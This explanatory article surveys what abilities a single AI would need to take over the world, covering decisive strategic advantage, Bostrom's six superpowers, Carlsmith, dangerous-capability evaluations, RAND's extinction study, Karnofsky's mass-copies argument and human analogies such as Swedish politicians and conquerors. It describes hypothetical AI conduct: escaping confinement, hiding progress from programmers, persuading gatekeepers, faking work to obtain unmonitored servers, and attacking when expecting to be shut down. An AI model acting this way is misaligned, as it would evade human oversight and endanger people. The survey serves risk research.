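# What Abilities Would a Single AI Need to Take Over the World?

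## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what must an AI do to gain one?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, rather than any group of people, ends up in control of the world. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen and what sort of system could do it. Much of their discussion relies on the term *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". The holder could also be a government or a company, and a good deal of recent writing concerns states that might use AI to gain such an advantage.

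*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else and to keep the AI under control. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how powerful the technology will be, but expect humanity to lose control of it. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" think AI will take over much human work without enabling any one actor to prevail over all the others.

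Whether an AI would try to take over is a separate question from whether it could. In the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala distinguishes a "value claim" (an AI may act on values that conflict with humanity's) from a "capability claim" (an AI may become able to do serious harm). The abilities an AI would need for a takeover belong to the capability claim.

### Ruling the world and wrecking it

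Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a fairly precise form of world domination. He used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It need not run everything. A superintelligent machine in this position might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life.

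Some later definitions add that the advantage must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how other countries might react to an American lead in AI, requires the holder of a decisive strategic advantage to be able to sustain its position indefinitely. An AI that seized several capitals and lost them a month later would not meet this definition.

Sotala considered world domination an unnecessarily strong test for a different reason. Suppose an AI launches an attack that destroys most of human civilisation and itself. The AI did not have a decisive strategic advantage in the original sense, because nobody rules the world afterwards, but the result is still a catastrophe. Sotala introduced the term *major strategic advantage* for such cases, meaning advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophic risk here is one that might seriously damage human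 well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more.

Humans have held the lesser advantage for decades. Sotala observes that the American and Russian nuclear arsenals could probably kill most of humanity, and that acquiring them took no superhuman intelligence. Yet neither country rules the world, so evidence that an AI could cause mass death is weak evidence that it could take over. Many published scenarios show only that an AI could cause mass death.

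### What counts as one AI

A single AI can be many programs running on many machines. Sotala calls it an individual takeoff if one system uses cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies of itself or of subordinate agents. In a collective takeoff, many separate AIs trade and cooperate until they jointly outgrow humanity.

The number of copies matters less than whether they act for the same goal. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter about strategic advantage, points out that all the running instances of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, because the program might not be a "strategic unit". If one model worked in a million offices, with each copy serving its own employer, two copies could well be working on opposite sides of a lawsuit. The copies would count as one AI for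 the purposes of a takeover if they coordinated on an aim of their own, and whether they could do so without anyone noticing depends on their abilities.

### Four tasks

No established theory lists the steps from an ordinary starting position to world domination. For the purpose of organising the arguments, it helps to split the work into four tasks:

- gaining resources;
- avoiding or surviving attempts to stop it;
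- overcoming organised opposition, including states with nuclear weapons;
- continuing to run once humans stop cooperating.

An AI might work on all four at once, and on some routes one of them nearly disappears.

Work on human extinction offers a partial parallel. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, described how a small team tried to work out what an AI would need to kill every human being. They concluded that it would fail unless it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and could carry on without human support. Taking over is a different goal, since an AI could govern a living population and would gain no power by killing the last isolated survivors.

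**Gaining resources.** An AI needs computing power and money, and probably people or machines to act for it. In a contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need roughly a hundredfold increase. A reader replied that an AI would not have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal or could capture a well-chosen fraction of the economy, such as the world's armies. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would plunder the world without serious repercussions. Gaining resources therefore depends closely on the next two tasks, since wealth is of little use to an AI that cannot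 defend it.

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an AI would have to avoid or survive attempts to stop it. Developers can switch a system off, and governments can seize or bomb the buildings that house it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of competition between states to build advanced AI first, warns that a well-resourced adversary could plausibly halt development at a particular data centre almost instantly. Sotala suggests that an AI might be protected from retaliation if it were impossible to trace, had allies who shielded it, or controlled an organisation that nobody could attack without enormous collateral damage. An AI might also take control without escaping. In the blog post *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation but is effectively in charge, because its advice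 has never been wrong and no employee will risk their job by ignoring it.

**Overcoming organised opposition.** Nuclear weapons make this harder than winning a war, because a defeated state may still be able to destroy the victor. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below disastrous levels, which would require meeting "a battery of demanding technical conditions". Amadori and colleagues quote a more confident view from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects an advantage that is "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

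Both positions concern a contest between states, and the argument applies only partly to an AI. Deterrence works by threatening what the other side values. An AI with copies in many countries and no attachment to any city has less to lose, although it would still lose power stations and data centres. The contest also need not be between humans and machines. In the discussion below Grace's notes, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI acting as strategic adviser to one of them. The AI could then act through a nuclear-armed state.

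**The AI must be able to keep running once humans stop cooperating.** Today people generate the electricity, make the chips and replace the parts. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability of AI systems to keep themselves powered, repaired and supplied without human labour. An AI that lacks it must be careful about what it destroys because, as Sotala notes, an attack on the human economy is also an attack on the AI's own supplies, to the extent that it depends on them. Unlike guns, which can be aimed at particular people, a pandemic potentially threatens the entire species, including the people who maintain the grid. A weapon that defeats the AI's opponents may therefore disable the AI as well, unless it can rebuild.

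How urgently an AI would need to become self-sufficient depends on whether people ever stop cooperating with it. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, raises the possibility that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed, or manipulate people's beliefs so thoroughly that nobody resisted. The reply acknowledges that this is speculative. If it did happen, the AI could go a long time without becoming self-sufficient.

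### Profiles of ability

Each of the four tasks draws on several abilities, and an AI may be much better at some than at others. An AI's *capability profile* is its level of ability in each domain, such as programming, persuasion, and long-range planning. A *sufficient profile* is one that would let an AI gain a decisive strategic advantage in a given state of the world.

In a given state of the world, an ability is necessary at some level if every sufficient profile of abilities includes at least that level of it. An ability is sufficient by itself if an AI with enough of it would succeed, however weak its other abilities were. Many different combinations of abilities may also be sufficient. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI could succeed with outstanding hacking and middling persuasion, and that another, a poor hacker, could succeed by persuading skilled people to hack for it. Then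 neither outstanding hacking nor outstanding persuasion is necessary, although it might still be true that any AI with neither would fail.

Sotala objects to discussing only superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at practically everything. The argument is that a superintelligence is worrying because it is assumed to have the abilities needed for a takeover, so an AI with only those abilities should be just as worrying. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and gives biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as examples. On this argument, an AI would need to excel only in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for a takeover. The worry therefore survives the common objection that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions.

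The logic is sound, but it does not show that a few abilities would be enough. Sotala chose those three examples because they could inflict major damage, and the chapter treats them mainly as routes to a major strategic advantage. The list for world domination may be much longer. Bostrom proposed six "cognitive superpowers", and there are other proposals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities a loss of control would require.

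A profile also leaves out an AI's position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats capability as one of five dimensions, alongside autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, and warns against reading the five as a checklist. A narrow ability can have large consequences if it operates through a powerful interface, while an AI that is brilliant at mathematics may have little influence outside the setting where people use it. So the "state of the world" in the definition of a sufficient profile has to include where the AI starts, such as in a sealed test environment or at the head of a large company.

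Nor does an attempted takeover imply a sufficient profile. Sotala sets out a simple model, due to Carl Shulman, of when aggression is rational for an AI. If *P* is the AI's estimate of its probability of success and *U* stands for expected utility, it attacks when

*P* × *U*(success) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(failure) > *U*(cooperation).

If an AI values failure at 0, continued cooperation at 10 and success at 100, it will attack whenever its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If it expects humans to destroy it even when it cooperates, the value of cooperation falls towards 0, and attacking becomes worthwhile even with a very slim chance of success.

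### Why the bar moves

Whether an AI's abilities are enough for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the defences, rivals and technology of the day. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Similarly, Sotala writes that the skill at biological attack needed to pose a major risk depends on how good the world is at biological defence. An attacker would need more skill against a society that detects outbreaks early and produces treatments quickly.

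Rivals matter in a similar way. Grace summarises Bostrom as saying that a project gains a decisive strategic advantage when it is far enough ahead of other projects in capability, and that the leader in past technological races has typically been a few months to a few years ahead. Whether such a lead is enough depends on how fast capability grows during it. Sotala argues that if two AIs could each win by preparing for long enough, each has a reason to act early, before the other does.

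Taking over one planet is hard mainly because billions of people and their governments would be in the way. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of Bostrom's following chapter, describes a threshold of ability above which an agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe, provided it is patient, internally coordinated and careful about existential risks. This threshold appears to be low, since human intelligence is already enough, and so are some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas.

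Automation can also reduce the abilities an AI needs to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala lists a high level of existing automation among the factors that make an attack more likely, because it reduces an AI's dependence on human workers. An AI that would fail while people run the factories could succeed once machines run them, even if its own abilities hadn't improved.

Whether a particular AI could take over therefore depends on the answers to three questions. Which abilities does a takeover need, given the defences and rivals the AI would face? Can great skill in one of them supply the others, either because training in one domain improves performance elsewhere or because the AI can use its existing abilities to acquire the rest? And does the unevenness of real AI systems, which researchers call jaggedness, undermine the idea that AI becomes dangerous at one broad level of capability?

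## Which abilities do published accounts say a takeover requires?

Most later lists of takeover abilities resemble the one in chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom drew up a list because he doubted that any general measure of intelligence would help. Suppose somebody showed that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. We would still not know what it could do in the world, and it might be good at little besides IQ tests. Bostrom therefore picked out six strategically important tasks, and said that an AI that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding "superpower":

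- intelligence amplification, meaning the improvement of AI systems, which the AI could use to raise its own intelligence;
- strategising, which would help it reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents;
- social manipulation, which it could use to recruit supporters, talk its gatekeepers into releasing it, or persuade a government to adopt some policy;
- hacking, which could give it stolen money and computing power, a way out of confinement, or control of infrastructure and military robots;
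- technology research, which could produce weapons, surveillance systems and eventually spacecraft;
- economic productivity, which would earn it money to spend on influence, services and hardware.

Whether an AI has one of the six superpowers depends on how it compares with other agents, and the standard is higher for some superpowers than for others. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the AI must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. For strategising, social manipulation and hacking, Bostrom compares it with its opponents, such as rival strategists or computer security experts. *Superintelligence 8* applies the stricter standard to all six. Bostrom concludes that only one agent at a time can hold a given superpower.

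The stricter condition, that an AI outproduce everyone else on Earth combined, goes well beyond the minimum an AI would need. An AI that met it would already have gained most of the resources it could want and would be close to victory.

Bostrom also thought an AI could start without all six superpowers. In his illustrative takeover, programmers build an AI that can help to improve itself, and it goes on to acquire whatever superpowers it lacks. It then plans and prepares in secret, perhaps using persuasion or hacking to escape confinement, and acts openly only once it is too strong to need secrecy. Bostrom suggests that either intelligence amplification alone or strategising combined with social manipulation could be enough to obtain the full set. These two starting points share no superpower, so on his account no single one is necessary at the outset. All six together would probably be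 sufficient for a takeover, provided that the AI has no intellectual peers and humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

He also retells a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI designs molecular machinery and then pays or tricks someone into assembling the first pieces. Only the technology research in this story is superhuman. Bostrom says the other steps need only human intelligence, including the planning, since a human thought of the plan.

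### A much lower bar for an AI without opponents

According to Bostrom, a patient, careful agent with no opponents would need only a low level of ability to eventually take over much of the accessible universe. He called this level the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold."

Bostrom thinks that even our ancestors of 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire, may have exceeded the sustainability threshold, although they had no realistic prospect of uniting under one agency. The threshold is so low because an unopposed agent can take its time. It could put off dangerous technologies such as synthetic biology for as long as it liked, and improve its education system and decision-making first. Natural disasters big enough to destroy it are rare. A species below some minimum capability soon dies out, but one past the sustainability threshold will almost certainly go on gaining capability.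 In Bostrom's view, present-day humanity lacks unity and wisdom.

An AI with ordinary human abilities could therefore exceed this threshold and still have no prospect of taking over an inhabited planet. The threshold indicates what an AI could do after winning, but Bostrom's superpowers are more relevant to whether it could win, because he defined them relative to other agents.

### Later lists

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set a lower standard than Bostrom did. He defined an AI as having "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The AI does not need to be better than humans at everything, or better than all humans combined at anything.

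Carlsmith adds two conditions that are not listed separately among the superpowers. The AI must engage in agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It must also have strategic awareness, which means its model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the board. A strategically aware AI could work out about as well as a human could what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off.

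These conditions are closer to necessary than to sufficient, and Carlsmith acknowledged that some systems that meet them might not be very threatening. Beating the best individual experts is different from beating the best human organisations with the best available technology. Carlsmith had not heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and doubted that one exists.

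To help developers decide what to test for, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, persuasion and manipulation, long-horizon planning, political strategy, AI development, self-proliferation and situational awareness. Situational awareness includes an AI model knowing that it is one, telling tests apart from real use, and knowing facts such as where its servers are and who has administrative access. Self-proliferation covers breaking out of the local environment, earning money to buy computing power, and running many other AI systems.

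This is a list of worrying abilities, which Shevlane and colleagues call non-exhaustive. The harm they have in mind could be much smaller than a takeover, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They expect the riskiest cases to combine several of these abilities, and leave it to further research to determine which combinations are worst. They also note that an AI may not need every ability itself, since a user, a hired worker or another AI can sometimes supply what is missing.

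Only the RAND team that studied human extinction presents its requirements as strictly necessary. Three of the four are abilities: control of physical systems, persuasion combined with concealment, and survival without human support. The fourth is the objective of causing extinction.

The team reached these requirements by working through nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate global warming. The main difficulty was survivors. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To find the survivors, an AI would have to keep operating after society collapsed. By then, the infrastructure it currently depends on would almost certainly have shut down, according to the RAND report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*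 (2025). An AI trying to rule people rather than kill them all would need to control power-station workers more than it would need to manage without them.

A fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes another set of abilities. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which later causes human extinction. Unlike earlier models, Sable reasons in numerical vectors instead of words, has a human-like long-term memory, and can think as one mind across hundreds of thousands of processors.

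Yudkowsky and Soares did not present these as requirements. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario", and that Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself until it became superintelligent. The video channel AI in Context dropped all three features when it retold the story. Its Sable reasons in text and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it made these changes because more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario, without a major design breakthrough. Both versions are stories, so neither is evidence that the abilities in it would suffice.

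The failure-mode analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki, from October 2026, moves furthest from a list of skills. To its five dimensions, which include access and persistence as well as capability, it adds the weakness of the safeguards that the AI faces. The combination is not meant to be sufficient for catastrophe. The analysis describes the underlying problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them:

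*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

The equation is shorthand, because there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. If control gets worse, *G* can grow even while the AI's abilities stay the same, so no fixed list of abilities could settle what a takeover requires. A growing gap doesn't prove danger, because safeguards may have started with a comfortable margin.

### Where the lists agree

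The table compares the four accounts that name particular abilities. It leaves out Sable, whose distinguishing features are ways of thinking, and the 2026 analysis, whose dimensions are too broad to match with individual skills.

| Ability | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues | RAND team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading or deceiving people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | Required |
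| Hacking | Hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offence | Not listed separately |
| Planning and strategy | Strategising | Agentic planning; business, military and political strategy | Long-horizon planning; political strategy | Not listed separately |
| Science, technology or weapons | Technology research | Scientific research; engineering | Weapons acquisition | Depends on the scenario |
| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification | Helpful, not required | AI development | Not listed |
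| Making money | Economic productivity | Helpful, not required | Part of self-proliferation | Not listed |
| Understanding its own situation | Not listed separately | Strategic awareness | Situational awareness | Not listed |
| Controlling physical systems | A use of hacking | Helpful, not required | Not listed separately | Required |
| Surviving without human maintainers | Not listed separately | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

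Persuasion or deception appears in all four accounts. Hacking, strategy and some kind of technical research appear in the first three, and an AI might well need them to meet RAND's requirements, for instance to hack into a physical system it had no permission to use. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the accounts are not independent. Carlsmith drew on Bostrom's list of superpowers when discussing how an AI might gain power, and Shevlane and colleagues cite Carlsmith. None of the lists is based on observed AI takeovers, since there have been none.

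Bostrom's list has no separate entry for three abilities on the later lists: survival without human maintainers, long-horizon planning and situational awareness. His AI does eventually build its own infrastructure, but he treats this as a product of technology research. Long-horizon planning overlaps with strategising, but Shevlane and colleagues also require the AI to adapt when obstacles or adversaries surprise it, and to do so in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. Bostrom's AI could hardly hide its progress from its programmers without situational awareness.

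These gaps most likely exist because Bostrom was describing a mature superintelligence, which he could assume had such abilities. Later writers had weaker systems in mind. A language model might program very well but lose track of a plan after a week, or fail to realise that it is being watched, and either weakness could ruin a takeover attempt.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being better than humans at anything, if they became numerous enough.

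Karnofsky begins with a single AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Once training ends, whoever trained it can use the same computers to run copies, and a rough count follows from one division:

copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

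Suppose that training took 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that each copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A copy would use about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in a year, so the training computation would be enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million copies, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a guide to how much computation advanced AI will need. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, and about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then rent more hardware with money they earned and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, which might bring their number into the billions.

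Karnofsky says the AIs would need at least one site where people could not switch off their servers. Human allies might rent one for them, or the AIs might create one by faking ordinary work on a company's own machines. From there they could recruit more people, develop weapons, and infiltrate other computer systems until they could overpower everyone else.

If this is right, none of Bostrom's superpowers is necessary at the start. But the argument still requires great breadth, because it assumes an AI with human-level skill at all remote work, and copying an AI doesn't add skills that the original lacks. If one copy can't tell when a person is lying, 300 million copies can't either. Bostrom made a related point when he imagined a very large collection of human-like minds that had the economic productivity superpower but not the strategising one.

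The calculation also gives only the number of copies the hardware could run. A company owns that hardware and would be running the copies for its own purposes and presumably monitoring them. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity.

### Other AIs as opponents

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI has no peers. In a world with many capable AIs, a rogue one would have to beat the others as well as the humans they work for. Carlsmith notes that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the AI's ability. He expects that by the time such systems exist, people will have much better ways to detect and contain them, some of them using AI. For example, narrow systems without goals of their own could watch for intrusions. Other misaligned AIs might also get in the way, since they would want power for themselves.

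Karnofsky thinks this balance of power would be little comfort if the AIs all had goals different from ours and were willing to cooperate against us. The relevant comparison would then be between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. So the disagreement is largely about whether AIs would tend to fail together. If developers use similar training methods that share a flaw, the AIs people rely on for defence may be no more trustworthy than the one they are defending against. A rogue AI that results from a one-off failure, however, faces many loyal systems about as capable as itself.

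Correlated failure would not necessarily put a single AI in charge. Carlsmith compares humanity's possible future position to that of chimpanzees, who have lost control of their fate to humans even though no single human rules the world. Many competing AIs could likewise disempower humanity without any of them gaining a decisive strategic advantage. To gain that advantage, one AI would have to defeat the others or have them join it on its terms.

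Loyal AIs might also be at a disadvantage. Making a system safe can be expensive or reduce its performance, and Carlsmith warns that cautious developers could therefore fall behind reckless ones. A rogue AI might then face many defenders, but ones somewhat less capable than itself.

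## Which human abilities have turned into power?

No AI has taken over the world, so people who ask what a takeover would require often look at how humans gained power, both over other animals and over each other. The abilities that explain human power over animals may do little to explain why some people have power over others, since almost everyone has those abilities.

### Why humans dominate other animals

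Bostrom's essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes humanity's position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" and not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a page introducing Bostrom's later book of the same title, argues that our fate would depend on a machine that surpassed us in general intelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

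Bostrom also thinks that a comparatively small gain in brain size and complexity gave humans their power. If so, a further gain might bring a machine a similar increase in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, that a much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. Elephants are presumably far cleverer than mice but don't govern them. Davis asked whether a supercomputer might likewise be far cleverer than us without governing us.

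*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made, including that a superintelligence would achieve "virtual omnipotence". This correction doesn't affect the point about elephants. Perhaps extra brainpower brings little power until a species can build up knowledge over generations, and then brings a great deal. That would explain why humans have so much more power than elephants. But evolution has produced only one clear case of a species crossing this threshold, so nobody can tell from it whether there is a second threshold above the human level.

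The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts much less weight on individual cleverness. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans prospered because they learn from one another so well that useful knowledge accumulates. He cites European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 after eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to make safe. The explorers were intelligent, but they had not grown up learning how to prepare it. Henrich also cites experiments in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but far better at learning by watching someone else.

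These explanations overlap, because learning from others takes intelligence of some kind. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asks why it must be general intelligence, since the decisive improvement might have been specific to storing and communicating information. Other commenters list candidates for that improvement from the research literature, such as handling symbols and sharing intentions.

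On Henrich's account, a brilliant AI without access to accumulated knowledge would be in the same position as the explorers. Language models have access to much of that knowledge because developers train them on a large share of what people have written, but the people they would have to defeat have access to it too. An AI might gain more from sharing knowledge better than people do. If one copy could pass on everything it learned to a million others, the copies would have an ability that no human society has had. Bostrom's list of six superpowers doesn't include this ability.

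The comparison with animals also leaves out most of what makes a takeover difficult. Gorillas never formed an alliance against us or tried to copy our weapons. And humans came to dominate gorillas collectively, over thousands of years, with no single person in charge.

### The test scores of politicians and executives

Sweden is an unusually useful source of evidence about power among humans. For decades its army tested almost every young man, usually at 18, before he could have had much of a career, so researchers can check which abilities came before success.

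Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the army's scores for men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office from 1982 to 2010. The written test covered problem-solving and verbal, spatial and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed men who scored in the middle band or higher and gave them a leadership score based on social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability.

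Mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the male population on the written test, and members of parliament averaged 0.84. Mayors' leadership scores were also about 0.7 standard deviations above average. Both scores rose at every step from losing candidate to councillor, mayor and member of parliament. Family background explains only part of this, because the gap in written test scores between elected politicians and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and everyone else.

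This advantage is real but not large. On a normal curve, 0.84 standard deviations above the mean is about the 80th percentile, so roughly one Swedish man in five would outscore the average member of parliament, and parliament has only 349 seats. The professions with the highest written scores also did not hold the most power. Among the groups that Dal Bó and colleagues compared, doctors had the highest written scores, followed by academic economists and political scientists, who had some of the lowest leadership scores.

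The pattern in business looks similar. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the same military tests to study 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. Noncognitive ability, as the psychologists judged it, better predicted who became a chief executive. On a score that combined both abilities with height, each weighted by how well it predicted appointments, the median head of a large company was in the top 5 per cent.

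For every man who ran a large company during those seven years, more than 100 other male managers had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief but did not get the job. Adams and colleagues conclude that good traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not enough. The traits also explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chiefs received.

Researchers disagree about whether the link between ability and earnings strengthens or weakens among top earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men and found a strong relationship between ability and wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Terviö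 (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, ran a similar analysis on Finnish conscripts. He found that the relationship became steeper near the top, and called the difference from Sweden a mystery.

Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a later paper in which Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the steeper pattern in both Norway and Finland, with more than 350,000 men in each country. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had very low scores. The dispute is about how steeply scores rise with earnings, and the scores themselves are much closer. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 per cent of earners scored on average one standard deviation above the median earner, which is not far from the Swedish plateau. None of these papers measures power directly, and a well-paid surgeon may have no authority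 outside the operating theatre.

It is even possible that too much intelligence makes a person a less effective leader. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory that Simonton had proposed in 1985. The theory assumes that people cannot easily follow a leader whose IQ is more than about one standard deviation above their own, and that people cleverer than the leader are likely to criticise. Let *z* be the leader's IQ in standard deviations above the group's average, and *F*(*z*) the share of the group who score below that. The leader's potential influence is then

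[*F*(*z*) − *F*(*z* − 1)] − [1 − *F*(*z*)].

The first bracket is the share of people who are less intelligent than the leader but still able to follow, and the second is the share who are more intelligent. For a normal distribution, the expression is largest at *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. Antonakis and colleagues put the average IQ of the office workers in the study at about 106, which implies an ideal leader with an IQ of about 124.

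Colleagues rated the leadership of 379 middle managers, and IQ scores were available for 171 of them. Ratings for most of the good leadership styles rose with IQ, peaked at around 120, and then fell. The fall is less certain than the rise because the managers' average IQ was 111 and, judging from the spread of scores, probably only about 15 of them were above 128. The ratings also measured how colleagues perceived the managers, not what the managers achieved.

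An AI might escape the penalty anyway by speaking to each person privately, at a level that suits them. Simonton's theory assumes that leaders do not simplify their message, because simplifying would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. That problem arises when a human gives a speech and has to choose one level for the whole room.

### Conquerors with small forces

Swedish mayors and executives rose through institutions to fill existing posts. An AI attempting a takeover would be seizing power nobody had offered it, so conquerors may be a closer comparison. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examines three conquerors who beat far larger opponents without an overwhelming lead in technology.

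Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés gathered allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital as a guest, and took the emperor hostage. The inhabitants drove him out in 1520, and he lost many of his men. He returned for the final assault the following year with around 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up at most just over 1 per cent of the army.

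When Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with only 168 soldiers, it was in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic. He was allowed near the emperor after promising that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue, captured him and gave orders through him. Later he allied with Inca generals to take Cuzco, the capital. A puppet ruler, Manco Inca, turned on the Spaniards and destroyed four columns of reinforcements but could not retake the city. Spanish control was not complete until 1572.

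Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons. Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better. Albuquerque also exploited local rivalries and had more help from home than the two Spaniards did.

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment explains these victories. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would not have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had practice. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century. The people they attacked had no experience of such visitors and often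 misjudged them.

If he is right, these cases support a reader's argument to Christiano that an AI could capture resources instead of outproducing everyone. Cortés, for example, took over an economy he could never have outproduced.

Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first accepted this and limited his claim to times of "chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three histories. He may have withdrawn it too quickly, because in none of the three cases did a small force conquer a healthy, united empire. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, but one of the dead was Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had taken over after the Spaniards fled. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, whose death led to the civil war. Albuquerque succeeded without plague or civil war, but he tried only to hold ports,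 not to rule the empires behind them.

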